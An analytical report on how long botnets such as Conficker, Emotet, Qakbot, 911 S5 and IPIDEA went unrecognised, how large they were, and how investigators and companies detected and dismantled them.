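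| Machines infected at the start | Doublings to reach 112,000 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 56 minutes |
| 100 | 10.1 | 93 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 2.3 hours |

Nobody has published the starting number. All three doubling times are averages over nearly 16 hours. Growth slowed towards the end as the worm ran short of machines it could reach, so the early doubling time was shorter than the average in each case.

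A mistake in Conficker's code let CAIDA test whether random scanning was driving the growth. Two of the 32 bits in every address the worm generated never changed, so its random probes could reach only a quarter of the internet. Before the outbreak, about 25 percent of the addresses scanning for the Windows service lay in that quarter, as expected by chance. Between 01:30 and 05:00 UTC on 21 November, the share among newly seen addresses rose to more than 70 percent, which is consistent with spread by random scanning. The share fell slowly afterwards, partly because the worm also spread by other routes, including scans of the victim's own local network.

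### Why recognition took a day for one and a month for the other

According to Bowden in *The last word*, Phillip Porras, who ran a large network of honeypots at SRI, noticed Conficker on 20 November. His honeypots caught several infections in succession, and colleagues soon told him they were seeing the same thing. On 22 November Microsoft issued an alert and PC World reported the outbreak. If Porras noticed the worm before midnight in California, it had been scanning for little more than six hours, and scans from fewer than 115,000 machines an hour were reaching the telescope.

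Conficker's size at recognition was therefore at most about 115,000 by the telescope's count, and Mirai's was probably between 64,500 and 300,000. The two sizes may be quite close, although Mirai took roughly 30 times as long to recognize. Conficker grew so fast that it became large within hours. A worm with a doubling time of 56 minutes grows more than 80-fold in six hours, so it can go from 1,000 machines to 80,000 in a single night when nobody reads the logs.

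The difference in time had a lot to do with what people expected. Before Conficker appeared, analysts knew which flaw a worm would probably use, and some were already recording the relevant traffic. Their honeypots also caught the program itself, so they did not have to infer its existence from a rise in scanning. In the summer of 2016, nobody had issued a comparable warning about cameras with default passwords. The honeypots in the Mirai study began collecting data only in November, when the botnet was three months old.

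After its first day, Conficker's live population seems to have grown much less than its published totals suggest. The telescope's highest hourly count before the second version appeared was 145,586, on 1 December 2008, only 27 percent above the first day's peak. Yet by late December SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million computers were infected. Porras and colleagues describe the 1.5 million as a cumulative count of addresses collected since late November. The hourly counts also missed some infected machines, which scanned too little to show up at the telescope every hour.

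### Automatic early warning

Software that watches telescope data might recognize an outbreak faster than people, who may take hours or days. An alarm that goes off whenever scanning passes a fixed level would often be wrong, because misconfigured machines and harmless surveys also cause surges. Zou and colleagues proposed looking for a trend instead. Early in an outbreak, almost all vulnerable machines are still uninfected, so each bot finds new victims at a constant average rate and the number of bots grows exponentially. Other surges rarely grow at a steady rate for long.

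The method estimates a worm's growth rate from counts of suspicious scans, using a Kalman filter to update the estimate with each new, noisy count. If the estimate settles around a constant positive value, the system reports a worm. If it wanders or hovers around zero, the surge in scans probably has another cause. In simulations of Code Red and Slammer, another fast worm, the method detected the outbreak when 1 to 2 percent of the vulnerable computers were infected. In the Code Red simulation, which had 360,000 vulnerable machines, that is 3,600 to 7,200 bots.

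Conficker's growth followed the smooth curve that the method assumes. The method might have failed with Mirai, which passed 3,000 to 6,000 devices, or one to two percent of 300,000, within its first ten minutes. Mirai's growth rate was also far from constant, as its doubling time went from minutes to hours on the first day. An operator who collects targets in advance and infects them all at once produces a jump, which a filter tuned to steady growth may discard as noise.

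Even after a correct alarm, someone still has to capture the program, work out what it does and tell the people who can act.

### The Conficker Working Group

Most of the delay with Conficker came after it was recognised. Microsoft published its alert on 22 November 2008, but an organised response did not form until the end of January 2009.

The defenders' main opportunity was the way Conficker received instructions. From 26 November, machines infected with the first version computed 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them. The operator could reach the botnet by registering any one of these names, so the defenders had to block them all. By about a week before Christmas, Porras's team and others, including Kaspersky, had reverse-engineered the program and could compute the names in advance. Rick Wesson of the security company Support Intelligence began to buy them with his own money.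 On 29 December a second version appeared, with a different list of names and new ways of spreading, including USB sticks.

One person could not pay for this out of savings indefinitely, and the effort against Srizbi had recently collapsed for lack of money. In late January, Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that manages addresses ending in .biz, to block the names that Conficker would use. Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, although it had never received such a request. On 28 January, the Shadowserver Foundation set up a mailing list for the people involved. Many of them met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, at a conference on domain name security that had been planned for other reasons.

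The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, 82 days after Microsoft's alert. By that day it had registered every domain name the worm would generate for the next ten days. Microsoft's offer of $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author attracted much more press attention than the group's work. Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the domain names ending in .cn, China's country code, though the group's members had worried about their cooperation.

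By then the botnet was far larger than when experts first noticed it. SRI's upper limits for the two versions in early February add up to 4 million active machines. When Porras first noticed the worm, fewer than 115,000 machines an hour were showing up at the telescope. The figures come from different methods, so their ratio is rough, but most of Conficker's growth came after experts knew about it. The security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked Microsoft's fix in January.

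Conficker's author reacted to the group within days. A version that could receive updates without contacting any of the domains appeared on 16 February. Another version appeared in early March, set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread across the country-code domains of more than 100 countries. ICANN had about three weeks to contact the authorities responsible for all of these country-code domains, and most cooperated. In March the group mistakenly left two names unblocked. Despite the group's efforts, nearly a million machines moved to the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another.

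The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. Nearly all considered it a success that the worm's author had not gained control of the botnet, and they saw the failure to clean infected machines as the main shortcoming. A year after the worm's release, its first two versions were still active at about 6 million addresses. It is hard to judge how much credit the group deserves for the lack of serious damage. The author did use the botnet once, in April 2009, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, but does not seem to have tried very hard to do more. Some researchers thought the publicity had scared the author off, while others thought the author was waiting for a buyer.

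### Malware that does not scan at random

The telescope formula assumes that a bot is equally likely to pick any address. Moore and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if the program leaves out parts of the internet, probes some parts more than others, or has a faulty random number generator. The effect depends on where the telescope's addresses are. Conficker's faulty generator reached only a quarter of all addresses, but that included a quarter of the San Diego telescope's addresses, so the telescope still received one in 256 of the probes. A small telescope with addresses only in the other three-quarters would have received no random probes from Conficker.

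A preference for nearby addresses usually makes a worm harder to detect from a distance. Suppose a bot sends 99 of every 100 probes to other machines in its office and the other to a random address. The average wait for one of its probes to reach Merit's 2016 telescope rises from three minutes to five hours. By then the worm may have infected the whole office, because addresses there are much more likely to belong to real computers. A monitor on the office's internet connection would also miss the 99 local probes, because they never leave the building.

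The relation between size and first trace can also fail. The result m/V holds only when a worm finds its victims by random probing, because the telescope detects the worm from its failed probes. If the operator starts with a list of vulnerable machines, few probes fail. The list would not include the telescope's addresses, since no machine there answers, so the botnet could infect everything on the list before it sent the telescope any packets. Mirai's operator may have infected the first few thousand devices this way, but made the list by scanning the internet from one server, which left a trace. The bots also began to scan as soon as they were infected.

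Other malware can spread without scanning. For example, a program could infect the browsers that visit a compromised web server, then infect other servers that those browsers visit. It would spread only as fast as people browse, because it would use only connections that its victims were already making. No network telescope would record it, however large it grew.

Conficker's second version could also enter a network on a USB stick or through a shared folder with a weak password, and neither route sends anything to a telescope. Its bots still scanned, but the telescope recorded only some of them. On 25 January 2009, CAIDA compared 1.27 million addresses that were scanning for the Windows service with 1.51 million that had contacted a sinkhole for Conficker. Only 580,722 appeared in both sets, so the telescope had recorded 38 percent of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole. Some machines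 were behind filters that blocked their scans, some scanned very little, and each set included some addresses that had nothing to do with Conficker.

Random scanning also works only because IPv4, the older and still widely used version of the internet's addressing system, has few addresses. The newer version, IPv6, has 2^128, and Zou and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a worm guessing addresses blindly there would practically never find a victim. Malware that spreads over IPv6 therefore has to get its targets from sources such as lists, local networks or its victims' contacts, and a telescope of unused addresses has little chance of receiving its probes.

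## Networks that were known for years before a takedown: Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet and Qakbot, two botnets of Windows computers that came to spread mainly by email, lasted for years after analysts had described them. By comparison, the Conficker Working Group announced itself 82 days after Microsoft's alert. The security company Trend Micro reported Emotet in June 2014, and police took over its servers in January 2021. Symantec knew of Qakbot by about 2009, and the FBI dismantled it in August 2023. At the takedowns, the authorities announced about 1.6 million infected computers for Emotet and 700,000 for Qakbot. Both figures are cumulative counts from the botnets' last year or so, long after analysts had identified them.

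### How malware sent by email reaches an analyst

Anyone who spreads malware by email sends every recipient a copy or a link to one. Security companies own some of the receiving mailboxes and filter customers' mail in others. The telescope formula therefore applies again, with monitored mailboxes in place of the telescope's addresses and messages in place of probes.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies monitor one mailbox in 100,000. A mailing of 10,000 messages then has about a 10 percent chance of reaching at least one monitored mailbox, and a mailing of 100,000 has a 63 percent chance. A mailing of a million would almost certainly reach at least one, and would reach about ten on average.

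The formula counts messages rather than bots. The first mailing has to go out before the botnet has any bots, so a sample can reach an analyst while the live population is still zero. An analyst also learns more from an email than from a probe at a network telescope, because the email leads to the malware itself.

Several companies came across Emotet at about the same time. Nagy (2019), in *Exploring Emotet, an elaborate everyday enigma*, dates the first sample that the security company Sophos saw to May 2014. Trend Micro's detection pattern for Emotet is dated 11 June, and the company described it publicly later that month. According to SecurityWeek's *“Emotet” Banking Malware Steals Data Via Network Sniffing*, the program arrived in spam about money transfers and shipping invoices. Allego, a Trend Micro analyst, worked from a Portuguese message that the company itself had received, possibly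 meant for bank customers in Brazil. The public description came at most two months after the first known sample.

Recognition can take longer if the operator sends emails to only a few countries, because fewer security companies will receive a copy. Many botnets also change their code with every download, which can hide them from antivirus programs that search for known code. An analyst who has a sample still has to recognize that it is new and not another version of familiar banking malware.

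### From one sample to the control servers

A bot must reach its operator's control servers, so the program has to contain their addresses or a way to work them out. Kaspersky's Securelist analysis *The Banking Trojan Emotet* lists 30 addresses from a late 2014 sample and 19 from an early 2015 sample. Three of the 30 belonged to well-known legitimate sites.

Analysts can also run a sample and record what it contacts. *2014-12-03* (2014), a published log of one Emotet infection, shows the computer contacting several servers within a few minutes and triggering a ready-made detection rule named for Emotet. Six months after the first public report, any organisation that used this rule could find Emotet bots on its own network.

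The operators tried to make this harder. The 2015 version checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use to test malware. If it was, it contacted a separate list of 18 addresses, none of which was a control server. Kaspersky thought the aim was probably to convince investigators that the servers were dead.

Outsiders with a correct list of Emotet's servers still could not command the bots, because the servers signed their replies with a secret key and the bots rejected replies without a valid signature. The bots also contacted IP addresses rather than domain names, so defenders could not take them over by registering domains, as they had with Conficker. Somebody had to get inside the operators' own servers to reach all the bots.

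### Emotet's change of business

Emotet began as a program for stealing from customers of German and Austrian banks. Securelist's *The chronicles of Emotet* records that Emotet's servers went silent in December 2014, returned in January 2015 and disappeared again that June for 18 months. The version that appeared in December 2016 no longer had the module for intercepting bank traffic. Check Point Research dates the module's removal to 2017, but agrees that the module had been the core of the program.

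The operators now made money by installing other criminals' malware. In 2017 and 2018, Emotet delivered the banking programs IcedID, Panda and Trickbot. Reports in August 2018 described Emotet installing Trickbot, which then installed Ryuk, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) states that the group sold other criminal groups access to infected computers.

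In 2017 Emotet infected a school district in North Carolina, disabled its network for about two weeks and caused losses of more than $1.4 million. The district's call to its local FBI office prompted the American investigation, three years after Trend Micro's report.

Security researchers acted against Emotet before the police did. In February 2020, Binary Defense and its partners began distributing EmoCrash, a small program that exploited a bug in Emotet to make it crash during installation. EmoCrash worked until the operators fixed the bug on 6 August. However, researchers did not share everything they knew about the botnet. Kaspersky obtained an Emotet module for spreading over Wi-Fi in April 2018, but the first public description of it appeared in January 2020.

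### The count of 1.6 million

Police in several countries took over Emotet's servers in the last week of January 2021. They replaced the malware on some of the servers with their own file, which the bots downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the bots off from the operators but left any other malware on the machines.

The official figure for Emotet's size comes from the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Foreign police working with the FBI gained access to Emotet servers abroad and identified the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. More than 45,000 of them appeared to be in the United States. The joint announcement by Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, gives no number of infected machines.

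The count covers 292 days. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network operator Lumen, gives an average of 40,000 distinct bots a day in 2019. Black Lotus Labs may have missed bots whose traffic did not cross Lumen's network. Still, the official count is 40 times the daily one. By the formula 1 + T/d, 40,000 machines that stayed infected for the whole period and changed address every seven and a half days would have produced 1.6 million addresses.

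Some of the difference must come from machines that joined and left the botnet. The Justice Department does not explain how it derived the number of computers from the number of addresses, so the share due to churn is unknown. The count also includes more than three months of a lull, which makes the period an odd one for measuring the botnet's size. According to Kaspersky, control-server activity began to decline on 7 February 2020 and did not resume until July, with no spam in between.

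The same announcement quotes an official who put the number of infected computers in the United States at hundreds of thousands. The official gave no period, so the figure may cover all the years since Emotet reached the country.

Emotet returned in November 2021. By March 2022 Black Lotus Labs had seen about 130,000 distinct bots in 179 countries, but few of them before mid-January. The number active at one time fell to 2,855 after 4 March, then recovered to 6,435 by the time the company published its figures. After less than four months, the cumulative count was about 20 times the latest active count.

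### Qakbot's early years

Sources differ by a year or two on when Qakbot began. An American indictment and *Qakbot* (2023), by Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, give 2008, while the security company Secureworks says the group has operated it since 2007. Symantec wrote in 2011 that the program had existed since at least 2009 and that its own team had monitored it for a couple of years.

Qakbot initially spread without email. According to Symantec, it first infected people who visited certain web pages, then spread through shared network folders and USB sticks. Monitored mailboxes therefore don't explain how analysts first found it, but they better explain why analysts could follow it later, when its operators relied mainly on spam.

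By the 2020s Qakbot was among the best-known malware. In 2022 it accounted for a quarter of the malware sites reported to URLhaus, a public database. Ransomware groups, including Conti, REvil and Black Basta, rented access from its operators. Team Cymru's *Visualizing Qakbot Infrastructure Part II* traced traffic between layers of its control servers from May to July 2023. On 2 June the American servers almost disappeared from this traffic. Team Cymru attributed this at least partly to Lumen blocking the next layer on its network. A private company could disrupt part of the system, but the bots remained infected.

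### Operation Duck Hunt

Qakbot had three layers of control servers. The outermost was made up of infected computers that an extra module turned into relays. The other two were rented servers, all outside the United States, and the innermost layer controlled the botnet. Each bot carried a list of 10 to 20 relays and tried to contact them every one to four minutes.

The FBI gained access to much of this system, including computers that the administrators used, and learned the encryption keys. An FBI affidavit released by the Justice Department (2023) describes the takedown plan. The FBI would use Qakbot's own commands to replace the relays' module with one containing a new key, which would lock out the administrators. It would then direct the relays to an FBI server. When a bot connected, the server would send it a command to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot.

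This needed a judge's permission, because it meant searching thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge. American court rules allow one warrant for such a remote search if the damaged computers are in at least five judicial districts. The FBI applied on 21 August 2023 and asked for 14 days to distribute the files. The operation began on 25 August, and Secureworks, which had monitored Qakbot for years, noticed the disruption that day. The authorities announced the operation on 29 August. France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia also took part.

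The figure of 700,000 appears in several accounts, with different meanings:

| Where the figure appears | Period | What it is said to count |
|---|---|---|
| FBI affidavit, introduction | "As of June 2023" | Active victim computers |
| FBI affidavit, detailed section | September 2022 to 15 June 2023 | Computers with an active infection at some time in the period |
| Krebs on Security | "In the past year alone" | Machines infected |
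| Shadowserver Foundation | July 2019 to August 2023 | Infections in the operators' database |

The affidavit's detailed section is the best guide to what the FBI counted. Only infected computers had the keys to communicate with Qakbot's servers, so the FBI could treat any computer that communicated with them as infected. It identified the computers by internet address. The affidavit contains a caveat about shared addresses but none about churn. About 200,000 of the computers appeared to be in the United States and still infected.

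According to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023), the infections in the operators' database spanned 230 countries. It would be surprising for four years of infections to total about the same as the last nine months of the FBI's count. The FBI may have counted several addresses for some machines, or the two figures may come from the same records with different dates attached. Shadowserver adds that some recorded victims were probably researchers' test systems.

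The live population at the takedown was probably much smaller. Krebs on Security (2023) reported on 29 August that the operation was removing Qakbot from tens of thousands of computers. Bots called in every few minutes, so most that were switched on should have reached the FBI's server within the first four days. If the report is right, the botnet then had perhaps a tenth as many machines as the headline figure. In the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, an official described a botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers "at various times", which could also be true if Qakbot had shrunk by August.

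### What became of the Qakbot group

According to American prosecutors, the group behind Qakbot kept committing crimes after the takedown ended the botnet. In May 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Rustam Gallyamov, 48, of Moscow, whom it accuses of leading the group since 2008 (*Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*). Gallyamov was not in custody, and the department believed he was in Russia. It also filed a claim to more than $24 million in seized cryptocurrency.

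Prosecutors allege that the group went on to break into companies without a botnet. Its members would sign employees up for so many email subscriptions that their inboxes became unusable, then pose as technical staff who could fix the problem and trick them into running malicious code or giving the group access. The indictment, *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), lists two ransom payments to Gallyamov in January 2025, totalling about 29 bitcoin, but no court has tested any of these allegations.

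### Why the takedown sizes say little about detection

Investigators needed years to turn knowledge of these botnets into control of them:

| | Emotet | Qakbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | June 2014 | By about 2009 |
| Size when first described | No figure | No figure |
| Takedown | January 2021 | August 2023 |
| Time between the two | 6 years and 7 months | About 14 years |
| Size announced at takedown | About 1.6 million | About 700,000 |
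| Period that size covers | About nine and a half months | About nine months |

Emotet had several hundred servers around the world. American officials notified authorities in more than 50 countries that hosting companies there had compromised addresses. Eight countries took part in the investigation, which lasted two years according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). For Qakbot, the FBI had to get into the administrators' computers, learn the keys and test its own software so that it would not damage victims' machines. It also had to keep the operation secret. The affidavit included a request that the court delay notices to victims, because the administrators might otherwise destroy evidence, change their behaviour or flee.

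The work of taking down a botnet does not depend on how many bots it takes for somebody to notice it. If the police had been ready to act against Emotet in early 2016, they would have found inactive servers. In 2019 they would have found roughly 40,000 bots a day, and in early March 2022 fewer than 3,000. Emotet's size when it was first recognized would have been the same in every case, because that had already happened in 2014.

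A botnet can shrink after analysts find it, as Sality did, so its size at takedown is not a safe upper limit on its size at recognition. Emotet and Qakbot show that a botnet can keep operating after analysts recognize it. Both went on infecting computers for years while security companies published their server addresses and sold products that detected them.

### What exists on their size when first described

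There is no usable figure for Emotet's size in 2014. Trend Micro's data put most infections in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with Germany the most affected country, but SecurityWeek's report on the data gives no total. Kaspersky's analysis of the 2014 and 2015 versions gives none either. Kaspersky later reported that Emotet had attacked more than 1.2 million users, but it did not state the period, and its software presumably protected some of those users from infection.

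For Qakbot, the earliest useful evidence is a partial count from April 2010. The bots uploaded stolen data to a changing set of servers, which Symantec found were easy to get into for anyone who understood a sample. Symantec watched two of these servers for two weeks and found in their logs over 1,100 infected computers at a national health organisation in the United Kingdom and over 100 on a regional government network in Brazil. These two groups alone give a minimum of 1,200 machines. Symantec published no total but called Qakbot "a smaller botnet". An example of the bots' instructions listed six upload servers, so the two Symantec watched may have received only part of the data.

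Even this count comes at least several months after Qakbot was recognized. Infosecurity Magazine's *Qakbot author is no crackpot, says Symantec* reports that Qakbot attacks twice rose above 200,000 a day in April of the following year, 2011. This much larger number does not measure the botnet's size, because one bot can attack many computers and many attacks fail.

Emotet's return is better evidence of a botnet being recognized while it was small. On 14 November 2021, at about 21:26 UTC, researchers' systems for tracking Trickbot detected it trying to download an unfamiliar file. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) reports that the researchers' software identified the file as Emotet, which they doubted until they had checked it by hand. According to a timestamp in the file, it had been built only 35 minutes earlier. It contained the addresses of 20 control servers. On 15 November, emails from the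 revived botnet reached the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors internet attacks.

Nobody published a count of the bots that evening. Several Trickbot botnets were delivering the file, so it could have reached many machines quickly, but Black Lotus Labs saw few Emotet bots for the next two months. The researchers had therefore recognised the new botnet well before its main growth. They had Emotet's old code for comparison and were already watching the malware that delivered the new version. They would have had neither advantage with an unknown program arriving by an unmonitored route.

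## Networks that rent out home connections: 911 S5 and the TV box botnets

The operators of Emotet and Qakbot had to send their malware to strangers, some of whom worked for security companies. The operator of a residential proxy botnet doesn't have to do this, and can even advertise the network on a public website. 911 S5, which rented out the connections of Windows computers, sold access openly for years before researchers showed in 2022 that free VPN programs were secretly adding computers to it. Later networks, made up largely of TV boxes, had more than a million devices or daily IP addresses by the time the public learned how they worked.

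### From recruitment to sale

A proxy operator first needs software running on a device in somebody's home. Some operators use pay-per-install schemes, in which middlemen earn a fee for every machine they add. Krebs on Security (2022) linked 911 to one such scheme, ExE Bucks, which paid more for machines in Europe, Canada and the United States and let affiliates install the program however they liked.

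Other operators pay app developers to include a software development kit, ready-made code that adds the user's device to the network. Spur, a company that tracks proxy services, found such kits in 42 percent of the apps for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's (Krebs on Security, 2026). Many of these apps mention the arrangement in the small print.

Frappier, Plante and Joly, at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada, worked out the next steps for 911 in *Illegitimate residential proxy services* (2022). The software opens a connection from the home to one of the operator's servers and keeps it open. Home routers normally allow connections that start from inside, so the owner doesn't need to change any settings. The device regularly signals that it is still available, and the service lists its address for rent. When a customer requests a web page, the request goes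 to the operator's server and then through the open connection to the device, which fetches the page and returns it the same way. Only the household's address is visible to the website, and the customer never contacts the household directly.

According to Lumen, small services mostly sell individual addresses, often those of home routers, to customers who want one in a particular city. Large services sell traffic by the gigabyte and try to collect as many devices as possible. They also rent from one another, so a company with 500,000 devices of its own can offer five million. The advertised size is therefore a poor guide to the size of the botnet behind it.

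### Why the machines attract little attention

A network telescope receives no traffic from software that only waits for instructions. It would record scans that customers send through the devices, but these would come from many people's tools and lack a common fingerprint like Mirai's. 911 told Krebs on Security that it blocked scanning, spam and file-sharing. If that is true, it blocked the kinds of traffic most likely to bring a device's owner a complaint.

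The websites that customers visit may notice an attack but be unable to stop it. In May 2026 somebody copied large amounts of data from sites hosted by the security organisation Qurium, spreading the requests evenly over more than 1.4 million addresses. If a site had blocked every address that made more than 100 requests an hour, 1.4 million addresses could still have made 140 million requests an hour. Customers also avoid addresses that others have already flagged. Lumen found scripts among the working files of a credit card fraudster in Vietnam that checked proxies against a fraud-scoring service, discarded the suspicious ones and picked addresses in the right American state.

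Owners have little reason to look for a problem, because the product works. 911's free VPN programs provided a VPN, and the TV boxes play films. Antivirus programs also gave little warning. When the Sherbrooke researchers checked six of the VPN programs' files against nearly 70 antivirus products, at most two products flagged any of them. Krebs wrote in a reply to a reader that antivirus companies seemed to class 911's proxy software as "potentially unwanted", a less serious category than malware, partly because the makers of such programs often sue.

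Companies that monitor networks are better placed to notice. Plume, which monitors home networks, began a long investigation of TV boxes after its operations centre saw a group of household devices sending abnormal amounts of data. Its staff did not know at first whether the cause was a hardware fault or something malicious. Infoblox, which monitors domain lookups for businesses, found that 65 percent of its customers' networks had looked up domains connected with residential proxies. By the end of 2025 it was seeing more than 500 billion such lookups a month. Proxy networks therefore leave plenty of traces, but observers can recognise the lookups only if they already know which domains belong to these networks.

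### 911 S5 from launch to arrest

The fullest account of 911 S5 is *United States v. Wang* (2023), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of its alleged operator, Yunhe Wang. Prosecutors allege that Wang began developing malware as early as 2011 and registered the domain 911.re in May 2014. They say he hid the malware in free VPN programs, including ProxyGate, MaskVPN and DewVPN, and in pirated software. The service ran on about 150 rented servers, roughly half of them from American companies.

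Sources disagree about when sales began. The indictment gives 2014, Krebs on Security implies 2015, and the Sherbrooke researchers thought the service dated from early 2018. The service certainly had a public website by 2016, at first only in Chinese, and a crime forum user was advertising access by then. It grew more popular when two competitors closed, VIP72 in August 2021 and LuxSocks in January 2022.

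911 maintained that its network consisted of people who had knowingly installed its software. Sources disagree about whether this was true of ProxyGate. The Sherbrooke researchers describe its users' participation as clearly stated and consensual, while the indictment includes ProxyGate among the programs that secretly installed a backdoor. According to prosecutors, Wang hired somebody in 2019 to disguise the malware and moved away from ProxyGate from about 2020 because antivirus programs detected it too often.

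The Sherbrooke group began its research in January 2021. With partners who could record traffic at some of the infected machines, it traced 911's proxies to MaskVPN, and analyzing MaskVPN led it to DewVPN. The researchers then installed both programs on virtual machines. About 15 minutes later, those machines were available for rent in 911's customer program, and the researchers could send traffic through them. Anyone with a 911 subscription and a spare computer could have run the same test if they knew which VPN program to install.

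The group presented its results in June 2022, and Krebs on Security published an investigation on 18 July. 911 denied any connection with the domains the investigation had linked to it. By 24 July it had stopped accepting new customers and payments, and on 28 July it announced that it was closing permanently, after data breaches that it said had destroyed customer records. The malware stayed on the infected computers, so somebody could have revived the network.

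Investigators had come across 911 through a customer's crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, criminals in Ghana and the United States used 911's addresses to place about 2,525 orders with stolen cards on a shopping site for the American military. The orders were worth $5.5 million, though card companies and investigators stopped most of them. Police arrested Wang in Singapore on 24 May 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. The authorities also seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers, some of which belonged to a new service allegedly meant to replace 911.

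| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Wang allegedly registers 911.re |
| 2016 | 911 has a public website, and a forum user advertises access |
| About 2020 | Antivirus programs frequently detect ProxyGate |
| June 2022 | Sherbrooke researchers tie 911 to two free VPN programs |
| 18 July 2022 | Krebs on Security publishes its investigation |
| 28 July 2022 | 911 announces its closure |
| 24 May 2024 | Police arrest Wang |

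The service was therefore publicly known by 2016 at the latest, but public proof that it relied on unwitting VPN users came six years later. Some people must have suspected this earlier, including the antivirus companies that flagged ProxyGate. The Justice Department does not say when its investigators first took an interest in the service.

Prosecutors put Wang's income from sales at about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022. That is roughly $9 a month for each of the 200,000 addresses that 911 offered. The department attributes 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, with losses of more than $5.9 billion, to addresses that 911 had rented out.

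### How many machines 911 had

The director of the FBI called 911 S5 "likely the world's largest botnet ever", but the figures for any one time are much smaller than the official total:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 19 million | U.S. Department of Justice | Addresses collected over the life of the service |
| 613,841 | U.S. Department of Justice | Addresses in the United States |
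| At least 200,000 | Indictment | Addresses on offer at any given time |
| Nearly 200,000 | Spur, July 2022 | Proxies for sale |
| 118,804 | Frappier and colleagues | Distinct addresses found from November 2021 to April 2022 |

Fortune (2024) reported the 19 million addresses as 19 million Windows computers, but a computer's address can change. If 200,000 computers had each kept an address for a month at a time, they would have used about 19 million addresses over the eight years. The real network also lost and gained computers, and the Justice Department refers to millions of infected computers in all.

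Krebs on Security described the Sherbrooke count as roughly 120,000 computers for rent, but the count is a total over five and a half months. It is still lower than the other two estimates, probably because the researchers captured only some of the addresses. One full pass through the listings took them about a week, and 911 rotated the addresses it offered.

The American figures also show that the total is misleading. The United States had only 3 percent of the 19 million addresses but about 21 percent of the proxies for sale (more than 42,000 of nearly 200,000, by Spur's count). Slower address changes in the United States could explain much of the difference, as with the American and German machines infected with Torpig.

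911 probably never had a million machines for rent at once. *Big Socks to Fill* (Kilmer, September 2022) reported that a rival network, IPIDEA, had over 2.2 million active addresses and was at least three times as large as 911 had ever been. This implies that 911 peaked at no more than about 730,000 addresses by Spur's estimate.

### BADBOX and BADBOX 2.0

Someone had to download the free VPN programs, but a TV box could come with the malware already installed. Claremont Graduate University (2025) dates the original BADBOX to 2023, when it came preinstalled on devices that ran the open-source version of Android. BADBOX 2.0 could also arrive after the sale, in an app from an unofficial store, so stopping factory installation would not have ended the botnet.

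Google's researchers and two security companies, HUMAN Security and Trend Micro, uncovered BADBOX 2.0 together. When Google sued the botnet's operators in July 2025, it put the botnet at over 10 million devices. That figure doesn't show how large the botnet was when they discovered it.

The action did not remove the botnet entirely. In January 2026, Krebs on Security reported that the people who controlled another botnet, Kimwolf, had shared a screenshot suggesting they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel.

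### IPIDEA

When 911 closed, its customers needed another supplier, and a service called PIA S5 Proxy marketed itself to them with an interface nearly identical to 911's. Spur found PIA in 2022 while examining a phone app called IPChanger. PIA's devices belonged to IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company that recruited some of them through free VPN apps. IPIDEA's start date is unclear, but Spur had been tracking it for a few months by September 2022. Spur counted 2.2 million addresses that month, which is an early public measurement of the network, and there is no sign that IPIDEA was trying to conceal its size.

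By January 2026 IPIDEA's website advertised an even larger number, 6.1 million addresses updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google then went to court to take down dozens of domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and route traffic. In one week that month Google had seen more than 550 groups of attackers using IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

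Estimates of the network's size before this action differ by a factor of about two. Krebs on Security gives a daily pool of nearly 10 million devices. Lumen reports that the botnet lost about a quarter of its victims and later grew to almost 10 million addresses a day, some six million more than just after the disruption. That would mean IPIDEA fell to about four million addresses from a little over five million. By either estimate, it had at least doubled since Spur's count.

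IPIDEA was working again within hours, though with fewer machines. It moved most of its bots to new servers by mid-May and passed its old size in early July. Lumen thinks links with at least four other large proxy services helped it recover by giving it other companies' devices to sell while it rebuilt its own stock.

### Popa and NetNut

NetNut, one of IPIDEA's partners, belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. Its traffic ran through Popa, a botnet made up mainly of TV boxes that had been active for four years by June 2026. The first published clues appeared in a 2025 report by the Chinese security company XLab, which listed at least nine domains that controlled infected devices. Most of Popa's domains went down in July 2025 with BADBOX 2.0, a closely related network, but several dozen new ones appeared immediately afterwards.

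Qurium traced the data copying that hit its clients in May 2026 to some of XLab's domains. Popa's oldest control domain bore the name of Ninjatech, a company founded by NetNut's head of research and development. Synthient, another company that tracks proxies, analysed Popa's software and found that devices running it were forwarding traffic from NetNut's customers. Several security companies published their findings on 18 June.

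NetNut and its parent company disputed this account. Ninjatech's founder said the company had sold the original Popa software years before and that neither the founder nor NetNut operated the network. Alarum rejected the word "botnet", called the software a tool for sharing bandwidth, and said NetNut strongly emphasized users' consent. Synthient had examined more than 20 publishers of apps containing Popa and seen none ask for consent, although the latest versions of Popa could ask for it.

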